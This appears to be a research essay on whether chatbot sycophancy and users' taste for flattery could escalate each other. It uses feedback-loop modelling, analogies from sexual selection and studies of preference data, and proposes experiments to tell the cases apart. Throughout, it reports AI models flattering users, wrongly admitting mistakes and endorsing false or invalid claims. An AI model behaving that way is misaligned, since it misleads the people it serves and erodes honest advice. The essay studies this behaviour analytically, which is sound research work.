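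The loop gain is how many points a one-point rise in the trait adds to it in the next round by changing tastes. With a gain of 0.4, an extra 10 points of flattery lead to 4 more points in the next round, then 1.6, then 0.64. Tastes and models keep influencing each other, but each increase is smaller than the last, so the trait levels off. With a gain of 1.2, the same 10 points lead to 12 more, then 14.4, and the trait keeps growing until it reaches its ceiling. A gain above one is equivalent to Bailey and Moore's condition, because the line of equilibria here has a slope of $1/a$, and $c$ exceeds $1/a$ exactly when $a \times c$ exceeds one.

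So evidence that chatbots shift people's tastes would not be enough to establish a runaway. As long as the gain is between zero and one, the trait would settle at

$$\frac{a \times \text{starting taste}}{1 - a c}$$

With a gain of 0.4, flattery settles at 1.7 times the level it would reach if taste were fixed, and with a gain of 0.7, at 3.3 times that level. A loop can therefore increase flattery substantially even when it doesn't escalate without limit.

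The gain depends on the company as well as on human psychology. Suppose a company trains harder on what people like, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.75. If taste is fixed, flattery rises from 0.20 to 0.30. If $c$ is 0.8, flattery rises from 0.33 to 0.75, because the harder training also strengthens the loop. A company that tested its training methods on people whose tastes hadn't yet changed could badly underestimate their eventual effect.

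The two lines above assume that taste depends only on the latest chatbot model, so people who stopped using a flattering chatbot would return to their starting taste within a round. Habits usually last longer than that. If half of each shift in taste carried over into the next round, a loop gain just over 0.5 would be enough for runaway escalation, because each rise would keep increasing taste in later rounds. But the two lines also let taste grow without limit, whereas people may have a bliss point, an amount of agreement they like best and beyond which extra agreement pleases them less. The loop would weaken as flattery approached that point.

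### What the loop needs

For tastes and models to keep escalating each other, exposure to flattery has to increase people's taste for it in every round, the changed taste has to reach training or affect which products people choose, and the model has to respond strongly enough. In the illustration, $c$ represents the change in taste, and $a$ represents both how that change reaches the company and how the model responds.

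The loop fails if any of the three fails. A company might collect users' votes faithfully but penalise sycophancy so heavily that the votes make little difference. Experiments on people can test whether exposure shifts taste. How the shift could reach a model, and how much the model might respond, dep
end on the route.

### New rounds of users' votes

The most direct route is training on users' own votes, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

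How strongly a model responds to a change in raters' preferences depends a lot on optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, raters preferred to see the false claim that muscle turns into fat endorsed 62% of the time. Suppose a few months with a flattering model raised this to 65%, and the company trained again from the same starting model. The share of endorsements would rise from 29% to 32% at pressure 1, and from 65% to 75% at pressure 4. These figures are again invented. For the loop to keep growing, ten extra points of endorsement would have to raise raters' preference by about eleven points at pressure 1, but only about three at pressure 4.

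Other parts of the training process weaken this response. If votes make up only a fifth of the reward, a shift in taste moves the reward a fifth as far as it would if votes were the whole reward. Votes from new users, whose tastes haven't changed yet, dilute the shift further. But the people who use a chatbot most may also vote most often, and the users whose tastes have changed most would then have more than their share of influence.

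### Competition between products

Changed tastes could affect a company through the market even if it ignores votes. Someone used to constant encouragement may find a blunter chatbot cold and cancel the subscription. If enough people do this, the company loses money and its managers have a reason to make the next version warmer and perhaps more flattering, without anyone having to intend that result. Companies also compare versions by how many users come back, so changed tastes can influence a product even if nobody rates an answer.

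This route is probably weaker in each round, because people want more than agreement from a chatbot, including correct code, low prices and quick replies, and many use whatever their employer has bought. Competition can also reduce flattery. If some users get sick of praise, a company can win them over by offering less of it, and the market may split into flattering and plain-spoken products. The arguments for both the market route and the voting route still rest largely on how the industry works, since nobody seems to have measured either from end to end.

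### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot with a memory can shift towards its user without any retraining, as the experiment with short user profiles suggested. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this shift with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

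The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history. They adapted the dilemmas from an online forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An AI judge counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 82% of a sample.

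| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

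The profiles were short summaries of the conversations, written by a model. For three of the models, they had a far larger effect than the conversations did. This is odd if knowledge of the user drives the effect, since the full conversations contain everything in the profiles. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction caused much of the effect. Length alone may also contribute, since unrelated text from synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama results are the least secure, because the researchers had to exclude many of the long histories, which made that model produce gibberish.

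Two of the models also explained political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Chat history raised these ratings only when the model could infer the student's beliefs, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is closer to mirroring than to plain sycophancy, since an explanation can match a reader's politics without being wrong.

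The study gives good evidence that a model can move a long way towards its user within two weeks without retraining, though the GPT 5.1 results show that this isn't inevitable. The researchers didn't measure the students' taste for agreement before and after, so the study can't show whether the students moved too. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* quotes Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, as saying that the benefits and risks of long interactions with like-minded models are still unknown.

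If users' tastes do shift, a chatbot's memory could let tastes and behaviour escalate each other separately for each user. Someone who gets used to encouragement might tell the chatbot to go easier on her work. The chatbot stores the request, and every later answer reflects it. A round of this loop could take days, whereas a round of training takes months. Her request also isn't diluted by millions of other people's votes. A few users could therefore end up in an extreme loop while the average user's taste hardly changed. However, memory can only bring out behaviour that the model can still produce after training.

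### Old biases that coevolution strengthens or weakens

People's liking for agreement could be old and still be part of such a loop. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated a similar process in a population of 1,000 animals over a million generations. While an ornament didn't exist, preferences for it drifted at random because females couldn't act on them. Once males began to develop it, any existing preference affected who mated. If the preference was strong enough to outweigh the ornament's harm to survival, the ornament became larger. Mate choice then linked the genes for the ornament and the preference, and selection began to act on the preference too.

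The researchers also made some ornaments more striking to the females' senses than others, and kept these differences fixed. The more striking ornaments became exaggerated more often. So an existing bias influenced which ornaments became exaggerated, and coevolution shaped the preferences afterwards.

Females in the simulation could also inspect more males before mating, but searching reduced their number of offspring. When ornaments carried no information about a male's quality, females largely stopped searching even when the reduction was quite small, and the ornaments stayed small. When ornaments did reflect quality, females kept searching even when the reduction was a hundred times larger. When both kinds of ornament existed, the uninformative ones grew as well, because females were already searching. Something similar may happen with flattery. Many people wouldn't pay for a chatbot that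 only praised them, but those who come for help with code or a tax form get flattered anyway, and their taste for flattery can change while they're there.

In Frame and Servedio's model, by contrast, a sensory bias hardly changed except in partly isolated populations. When different males stood out in different habitats, any link between ornament and preference that formed in one habitat broke up as the animals mixed. Training on everyone's votes resembles the mixed population because one person's changed taste has little effect on the average. A chatbot with a memory keeps each user's taste and the model's response to it together, which is another reason to think personal loops could be stronger than shared ones.

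Coevolution can also lead a population to resist a trait that exploits it. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* lists several insects whose females have evolved defences against males, including fruit flies that have become less sensitive to harmful proteins in seminal fluid. In the two-line model, such resistance reduces flattery because the trait follows taste. But in one case that Mead and Arnold describe from biological models of the conflict, males' displays and females' resistance both keep increasing at a steady rate and never reach a balance.

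Something similar could happen with chatbots if a company aimed for a fixed level of user satisfaction. As users grew tired of praise, each compliment would please them less, and the company might respond with more or subtler compliments. In the model's terms, $a$ would rise as taste fell, and flattery could keep increasing while people liked it less.

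## What observations would tell the two apart?

A long tail looks the same whether females always liked long tails or came to like them as the tails grew. So biologists study the females as well as the ornament. They compare females from groups where males have the ornament with females from groups where males never had it, or put females from one period together with males from another. Researchers can make similar comparisons with chatbots and their users. Comparing across periods is easier with chatbots in one respect, because a company can keep an old model and run it unchanged years later.

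### Swords on fish that never had them

Male green swordtails have a "sword", a long, coloured extension of the lower tail fin, and females prefer males with longer swords. Basolo's *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference* (1996) tested whether this preference is older than the sword by studying related species whose males have none. She attached an artificial coloured sword to one male and a transparent one of the same length to another, so that surgery and awkward swimming would affect both alike. All six females tested in each of two platyfish species preferred males with coloured swords, as did 13 of 14 in *Priapella olmecae*, a fish from a neighbouring genus.

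The *Priapella* result is the most important because *Priapella* lies outside the swordtails' genus and none of its known species has a sword. Platyfish, by contrast, belong to the same genus as swordtails, and *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* puts the origin of the sword in the ancestor of the whole genus, with a later loss in platyfish. If that is right, female platyfish's taste for swords could date from a time when their ancestors had them. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, reviews the later work and still considers the bias older than the sword.

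Basolo also explained how to check whether the preference has changed since the lineages split. A researcher measures how steeply females' response rises with sword length in each species, then compares the slopes. If the preference hasn't changed, the slopes should match. If sword and preference have escalated each other, the slope should be steeper in swordtails.

The slopes differed, but in the opposite direction. Basolo (1998), *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, found that the swordless *Priapella* had the stronger preference and concluded that the bias is "not evolutionarily fixed". This doesn't fit well with a runaway in swordtails. It would fit resistance if female swordtails became less responsive after swords appeared. But the preference may have strengthened in *Priapella* instead, and a comparison of two living species can't show which of them changed.

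Biologists also disagree about what the females like. Ord thinks they have a general preference for large mates, and that a sword is an easy way for a male to look bigger. But Basolo found no preference for larger bodies in *Priapella*, so a liking for size can't be the whole explanation in that case. Tests of chatbot users face the same difficulty, because an agreeable answer is often warmer and more confident than a critical one, and people may like it for its tone or for its agreement.

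### Guppies and orange fruit

*A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference* (Rodd, Hughes and colleagues, 2002) investigated whether female guppies, which generally prefer males with larger, brighter orange spots, first evolved this preference as an attraction to orange food. The researchers had seen wild guppies in Trinidad compete for orange fruit that fell into their streams, so they put painted discs in the streams and counted pecks. Adult females pecked the orange disc 117 times, the red one 68 times, and the black, green and yellow discs 13 times in total. Males also pecked almost only the orange and red discs, which would be odd if the attraction had begun as a way of choosing males.

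In the laboratory, the researchers tested 149 descendants of fish from six wild populations. In populations where females pecked more at orange discs, they also preferred males that were a more intense orange. Differences in pecking accounted for 94% of the variation in mate preference between populations.

This figure is remarkable but comes from only six data points. Rodd and colleagues also point out that the populations may once have been equally attracted to orange. Selection on mate choice could then have changed the females' preferences, and also their interest in discs if the same genes affect both. So a close match between an old bias and a present preference doesn't show that the preference has been constant.

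Fuller, Houle and Travis (2005) made a more general objection in *Sensory Bias as an Explanation for the Evolution of Mate Preferences*. Biologists had been using sensory bias to explain both why males evolve particular signals and why females have particular preferences. Explaining the signals requires only a bias that males can exploit. To explain the preferences, selection in other settings, such as finding food, must mainly shape the preference, and mate choice must have a negligible effect on it. Evidence that a signal suits an old bias does not test either of these conditions.

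Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, later examined the link between food and mate preferences in simulated neural networks. Selection on food preferences changed mate preferences only slightly and inconsistently, and the two could evolve in different directions despite the link. These results come from simulations, so they may not hold in real guppies. Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments*, argues that theory can't settle which kinds of selection on preferences matter most, and that biologists have to measure them.

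The objection applies to chatbots. People's existing liking for agreement could explain how the flattery began, but not what happens to that liking after a year of using a flattering chatbot.

### Partners from the past and the future

Biologists can observe change more directly with a time-shift experiment, in which organisms from one date meet partners from earlier and later dates. This requires stored organisms, which can be preserved in the mud at the bottom of a pond. Water fleas called *Daphnia* leave dormant eggs there, and a bacterium that infects and sterilises the fleas leaves dormant spores.

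*Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with water fleas and parasites revived from the mud of a Belgian pond. The researchers cut cores of mud into slices two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. They then exposed fleas from each slice to parasites from the same slice, the older slice below and the newer slice above. On average, parasites from the same slice infected 65% of the fleas, compared with 55% for parasites from the older slice and 57% for those from the newer one. The parasites had apparently adapted to the fleas around them, then lost some of that advantage as the fleas changed.

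Yet the rate at which parasites infected fleas from the same period showed no overall trend. Someone who measured only that rate each year could easily have concluded that neither the parasites nor the fleas were evolving. A chatbot company that tracks users' satisfaction with its latest model could make the same mistake, because satisfaction may stay level either when nothing is changing or when models and tastes are changing together.

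The timing of samples matters too. In the researchers' simulations, parasites from the near future infected fleas best. When the researchers pooled many generations, as a slice of mud does, parasites from the same period did best, and when they pooled even more, the pattern disappeared. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues add in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* that samples taken close together can't distinguish a steady arms race from a cycle. In an arms race, parasites from further in the future keep getting better at infecting today's hosts. In a cycle, they get better for a while and then worse. So if users in 2026 liked flattery slightly more than users in 2025, that could be the start of a long escalation or a passing fashion.

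The method also works for studying coevolution between the sexes. *Male-Female Coevolution in the Wild* used dormant brine shrimp from three different years across a 23-year period. Salon's *Time-travel sex* (2011) reported that females survived better with males from their own time than with males from earlier or later years.

Time-shift experiments can show that both partners changed, but each may have been responding to something else, such as warmer water. *It takes all the sequencing you can do* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment that dealt with this problem, using worms and a bacterium that infects them. The researchers let some populations of the two evolve together and kept others apart as a "coevolution-free" control. Any change that appears only when the partners live together is much more likely to come from their effect on each other.

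### Five tests for chatbots

In the following table, an agreeable answer is the more flattering of two answers that are otherwise as similar as possible.

| Test | Exploitation predicts | Runaway predicts | Resistance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and experienced users judge the same answers | Both groups like agreement equally | Experienced users like it more | Experienced users like it less |
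| People use a flattering or a plain chatbot, assigned at random, then choose blind | The groups choose alike | The flattered group picks agreeable answers more often | The flattered group picks them less often |
| People judge the same stored pairs of answers every year | Agreeable answers win equally often each year | They win more often | They win less often |
| Raters of one date judge models of another | Raters of every date find a given model's flattery equally appealing | Later raters find it more appealing | Later raters find it less appealing |
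| Successive models learn from a fixed or a refreshed panel of raters | Both series flatter equally | The refreshed series flatters more, by a growing margin | The refreshed series flatters less |

Comparing new users with experienced ones is the easiest test and probably the weakest. It resembles Basolo's comparison of swordless and sworded species, except that people choose how much they use chatbots. New users have also already experienced flattery from salespeople and kind friends. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, had a similar problem with 95 birds of 12 species. Hungry birds directed about 62% of their gazes at white dots rather than stripes, and whether their species had dotted plumage made no significant difference. This suggests an old bias, but the researchers couldn't fully rule out an effect of earlier experience,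 such as eating round seeds.

Random assignment keeps differences in who chooses to use AI from skewing the comparison. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned participants to talk to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one, and participants did not know that this was the difference. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices would be carried out, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

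This is a good way to measure what people want, but the two groups used different chatbots. If more people in the sycophantic group ask for theirs again, they may be acting on a taste they already had. To detect a change in taste, researchers need to have both groups judge the same answers afterwards.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the two halves of such a test as separate studies. In one, participants used a randomly assigned chatbot for three weeks without knowing which kind they had. In the other, participants briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging style, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and chose among them. Offering the first group this choice at the end of their three weeks would come close to the test in the table.

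Stored answers can show whether tastes drift across a population. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a similar design to study rising standards, with blind votes on pairs of unchanged models. For sycophancy, storing the answers themselves would be better, because even an unchanged model may answer differently under new settings. Researchers should also choose questions whose answers won't become dated, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with a sister rather than a question about the latest phone.

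A full time-shift experiment, in which past and present raters each judge past and present models, is harder because the raters of 2023 can't judge today's models with the tastes they had then. But their recorded votes still exist, and today's raters can judge the same answers. Researchers could fit a reward model to the old votes to estimate how the earlier raters might have judged today's models. A reward model can be unreliable on answers unlike any its raters saw, so researchers would need to check these predictions against the judgments of people new to AI.

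The test with two panels is the only one of the five that covers the whole loop, from models to tastes and back to models. It starts with two copies of the same model, trained with the same prompts and method. One copy learns from a fixed panel, whose members don't use the study's chatbots between rounds. The other learns from a panel refreshed each round with people who have just spent a month using the latest version of that copy. The fixed panel corresponds to the worms that evolved without their pathogen.

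Recognising runaway escalation would take several rounds. In the two-line model of chatbots and users, with a loop gain of 0.4, the refreshed series would be 8 points more sycophantic than the fixed one in round 2, 11 points in round 3 and 12 in round 4. With a gain of 1.2, the gap would be 24 points, then 53, then 80, where it would stop growing because every answer in the refreshed series would be sycophantic. Both cases show a gap in round 2, so a study that stopped there wouldn't show whether the gap was about to level off. The other four tests wouldn't show this either, because they measure only changes in taste.

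### A trial with invented numbers

Suppose researchers recruit 3,000 adults who rarely use chatbots and randomly divide them into three equal groups. For eight weeks, one group uses a chatbot that flatters in 30% of its answers, another uses a version that almost never flatters, and the third uses no chatbot. Before and after, everyone judges the same 20 pairs of stored answers without knowing where they came from. At the start, people in every group pick the agreeable answer 62% of the time. These numbers and the possible results below are invented.

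| Group | Before | After, if taste is fixed | After, if flattery strengthens taste | After, if flattery weakens taste | After, if plain answers weaken taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Plain chatbot | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| Flattering chatbot | 62% | 62% | 68% | 56% | 62% |

The two chatbot groups end up six points apart if flattery strengthens the taste for agreement, but also if flattery does nothing and people come to appreciate candour. To distinguish these two cases, a researcher needs the group without a chatbot or the measurements from the start.

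A trial this size could comfortably detect a six-point change. If individuals' rates of choosing agreement have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 1.6 points. With only 100 people in each group, it would be about 5 points, and the trial could easily miss a real change of three or four points.

Suppose the flattered group does rise to 68%. Thirty extra points of flattery would then have strengthened the preference by six points, so ten extra points would strengthen it by about two. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, a self-sustaining loop needed ten points of flattery to strengthen the preference by about eleven points at optimisation pressure 1, or about three at pressure 4. Two points would fall short in both cases, giving a loop gain of roughly 0.2 at pressure 1 and 0.7 at pressure 4, even if users' votes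 made up the entire reward. A trial could therefore show convincingly that flattery changes people and still provide evidence against runaway escalation.

A result of no change, with a margin of 1.6 points, would make it unlikely that ten points of flattery strengthen the preference by much more than half a point in eight weeks. Longer use might have a bigger effect, especially if people come to rely on the chatbot for advice they once got from friends.

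The researchers should test everyone again after a month without the chatbots, because a taste for flattery that fades within a day could hardly influence a model that a company trains six months later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured whether people chose to share their feelings with an AI or a human, and in its early experiments they chose immediately after the conversation. Any shift might therefore have been a brief effect of what participants had just done, which was one reason for a month-long follow-up.

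### How the results could mislead

People who like agreement may use chatbots more because chatbots provide it. Heavy users would then favour agreeable answers even if no one's taste had changed. Random assignment prevents this problem at the start of a trial, but it can return if people drop out. If a tenth of the flattered group dislikes the praise and quits, and these people had picked agreeable answers only 42% of the time, the group's average would rise from about 62% to about 64% with no change in anyone's taste. The researchers therefore need to test the people who quit as well.

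Changes in what people ask can produce a false trend in ordinary voting data. Suppose agreeable answers win 70% of votes on personal questions and 50% on factual ones. If personal questions grow from 40% to 60% of the total, the overall share won by agreeable answers rises from 58% to 62%, even though people judge answers to each kind of question as before. Having people judge the same stored pairs of answers every year avoids this problem.

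If users' standards rise, it could look as though they are growing resistant to flattery. Suppose people once rated a flattering answer 7 out of 10 and a candid one 6, and now rate them 6 and 5. They have become harder to please, but their preference for the flattering answer hasn't changed. A researcher who had collected ratings only for the flattering answer would think that users were tiring of flattery. The tests should therefore ask people to choose between two answers, and record separately whether they find either acceptable.

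Users may also get better at noticing errors. They would then reject more answers that endorse a false claim, even if they enjoyed agreement as much as before. To control for this, researchers could tell all raters beforehand which claims are false, or include pairs in which both answers are accurate but one leaves out a needed criticism. To separate agreement from warmth, they could also include a warm answer that disagrees and a cold one that agrees.

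Rising optimisation pressure can also make newer models flatter more while users' tastes stay fixed, so the two-panel test must apply the same pressure to both series in every round. Running the whole test at two levels of pressure would be worthwhile, because a reassuring result from a lightly trained research model might not apply to a commercial one.

Finally, tastes may already be at a ceiling. If people choose the agreeable answer 97% of the time, further exposure can hardly raise that figure, so a null result would be weak evidence about whether exposure had strengthened the taste earlier. One solution, suggested by Basolo's slopes, is to test several strengths of flattery, from a mild compliment to extravagant praise. People whose preference for mild praise can't rise any further may still accept more praise than before, or their bliss point, the strength they like best, may have moved.

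A ceiling is harder to detect if people reached it through years of chatbot use before the trial. In that case, it may be more useful to take flattery away. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of heavy users to a chatbot that doesn't flatter for two months, while the rest keep their usual one. If the taste for agreement falls in the first group relative to the second, exposure had probably been keeping it high. If it doesn't, the taste may never have depended on chatbots, or two months may be too short to undo the effect of several years of praise.

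## Did people like agreement before these models existed?

Psychologists had been measuring people's taste for agreement for decades before these chatbots existed. Their experiments are the human counterpart of Basolo's tests on swordless fish, because the participants had never used a flattering chatbot. So many people now use chatbots that researchers may soon struggle to find participants who haven't.

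### Flattery between people

Psychologists use the word "ingratiation" for attempts to make someone like you, whether by praising them, agreeing with their opinions or doing them favours. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) pooled the existing studies of how well it works. Ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance, and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator.

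*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post about this research, lists Gordon's results from 69 studies by tactic. People mildly liked both flattery and agreement with their opinions, with effects of 0.31 and 0.23, while doing favours had an effect of only 0.05. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who received flattery would give a higher rating than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time. For agreement, the figure is 56%.

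Ingratiation worked less well when its target recognised it, though even obvious flattery usually kept some effect. Effects were also much smaller in real workplaces than in laboratories, and the average workplace effect was negative. When one reader of the post wondered whether flattery works only on people who have just met, a reply pointed out that the setting made no significant difference in Gordon's data after accounting for how obvious the flattery was. Colleagues may be better at spotting flattery than strangers in a laboratory.

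This casts some doubt on whether flattery will keep working on chatbot users. Chatbots flatter the same people day after day, often not very subtly, so users might become resistant by learning to discount it. But Gordon compared different studies, and none of them followed the same people as they got used to a flatterer.

Seeing through flattery may not protect people completely, either. In a 2010 study described in Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this with an advertisement for a new department store that praised readers' sense of style. According to HKUST, their university, 55 students in one experiment gave instant and considered responses to such a leaflet, then answered more questions about the store three days later. Readers overwhelmingly recognised the flattery as a sales trick. Even so, their instant reactions to the store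 were more favourable than their considered ones, and better predicted whether they said they would buy something there or join its club. A user's quick thumbs-up probably captures more of the instant reaction than a careful annotator's rating does.

Gordon found that the effect of ingratiation also depended on whether the person judging it was its target or an onlooker. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that onlookers may approve of a sincere-sounding compliment when they think about it, but that their first reaction is less favourable because they compare themselves with the person who received it. An annotator who reads a chatbot's praise of a stranger's poem is an onlooker, while the user who wrote the poem is the target. A company that switches from annotators' ratings to users' votes could therefore find a stronger liking for flattery even if nobody's taste had changed.

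### Flattery from a computer in 1997

All this flattery came from people or from a shop's marketing department, but flattery from a computer can also affect people. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them generic comments, sincere praise or insincere praise. Those who got insincere praise knew it was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer than those who got generic comments. Their responses were much like those of the people who got sincere praise.

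With about 14 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of around one standard deviation, more than three times Gordon's average for flattery. So either the computer's praise had an unusually large effect, or the researchers were somewhat lucky to detect one. The result is still useful here because the participants liked praise from a computer long before developers trained chatbots on human preferences.

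### Early votes on chatbot answers

Preference data from the first years of preference training is more direct evidence. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, one of the older public collections, in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. The crowdworkers who made its comparisons had at least not spent years talking to flattering chatbots.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this collection to work out which features of an answer people had been choosing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. The researchers then estimated a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature, so that

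$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

This is the usual reward-model formula, except that the score gap is now a sum of contributions from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture nearly everything the larger model could use.

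No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. Because the formula accounts for the other features, the effect of matching beliefs is fairly close to a measure of people's taste for agreeable answers.

Even six points can have a large effect. Suppose raters prefer the answer that endorses the false claim that muscle turns into fat 56% of the time, instead of the 62% in the earlier illustration. Training at optimisation pressure 4 would still double the share of answers that endorse the claim, from 20% to 40%.

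When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select answers, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same model chose more truthful answers when the conversation it was shown included an explicit request from the user for truthful answers. In direct comparisons, people tended to prefer a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake, but not always. The assistants of the time did flatter users. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it.

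### Three sets of votes compared

Sharma and colleagues' analysis does not account for the possibility that people prefer an answer matching the user's belief because the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore judged the user's claims as well as the answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections of human preferences and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader labelled each claim, for instance as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

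The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The row on answers that differ is calculated from the published shares.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | Users of a public website for comparing models | Annotators in five countries |
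| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Wins for the more agreeable answer when the two differ | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but had almost no advantage in Community Alignment. The 59% figure happens to match flattery's advantage in Gordon's studies, though the two measure different things.

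Much of the preference for agreement also seems reasonable. It was large when users had their facts right, and people disliked being wrongly contradicted. In Chatbot Arena, only the losing answer pushed back inappropriately in 6.3% of comparisons, and only the winning answer did so in 2.2%. The preference for actual sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement, was smaller. Only the winner agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons and only the loser in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

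The usual explanation, that raters teach models to flatter because they like being agreed with, looks much weaker than I think most people would guess.

Moral claims are the big exception. A user might insist, for example, that a colleague deserved to have her files deleted. When users made invalid moral claims of this kind, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so the sample may be small and the 2.3-point result could easily be chance, but the gap of more than 25 points between the two collections is harder to attribute to chance.

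The gap also depended on how open users seemed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when a user with a valid claim seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when they seemed open to it. When a user who seemed open made an invalid claim, the gap was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

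HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers leaned towards agreement about as much as Chatbot Arena's users did, so the pattern can't be explained by saying that users like flattery and paid annotators don't. The instructions may matter more than the pay. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to put themselves in the user's place, which made them something like the target of the flattery. By contrast, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment, a project about diverse values, may have led its annotators to judge with those values in mind.

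Language doesn't explain the difference, since the gap was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment. A general American liking for agreement doesn't explain it either, because American annotators in Community Alignment favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when users had their facts wrong but disfavoured it by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. Each of these last two figures rests on only a few hundred comparisons.

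The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written, which may explain some of the gap. Sharma and colleagues' formula adjusts for that, but the gap doesn't. The gap also depends somewhat on the grader. With two other AI graders, it fell to 9.2 and 7.1 points in HH-RLHF, though Community Alignment always had the smallest gap. The graders often disagreed about which answers were inappropriate, and one flagged 42% of the answers while another flagged 31%.

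### Agreement without anyone's vote

Even if nobody voted, people's liking for agreement could reach a model through their ideas of good behaviour. In the experiments with written rubrics, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values and groups of values that other researchers had catalogued in real conversations with AI. An AI model classified 2,072 of them (57.5%) as able to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave them too much weight. These included harmless values such as helpfulness and thoroughness.

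The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each of the 20 values they had selected, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position and rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria, the largest difference for any value. On average across the 20 values, emphasising a value raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 2 points compared with a neutral judge, and emphasising its opposite lowered it by about 1.

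A liking for agreement can come from ordinary language. Many people would call a friend supportive for taking their side, and language models are trained on a great deal of text by such people. This idea of support is much older than chatbots, and a model can learn it without any change in users' tastes.

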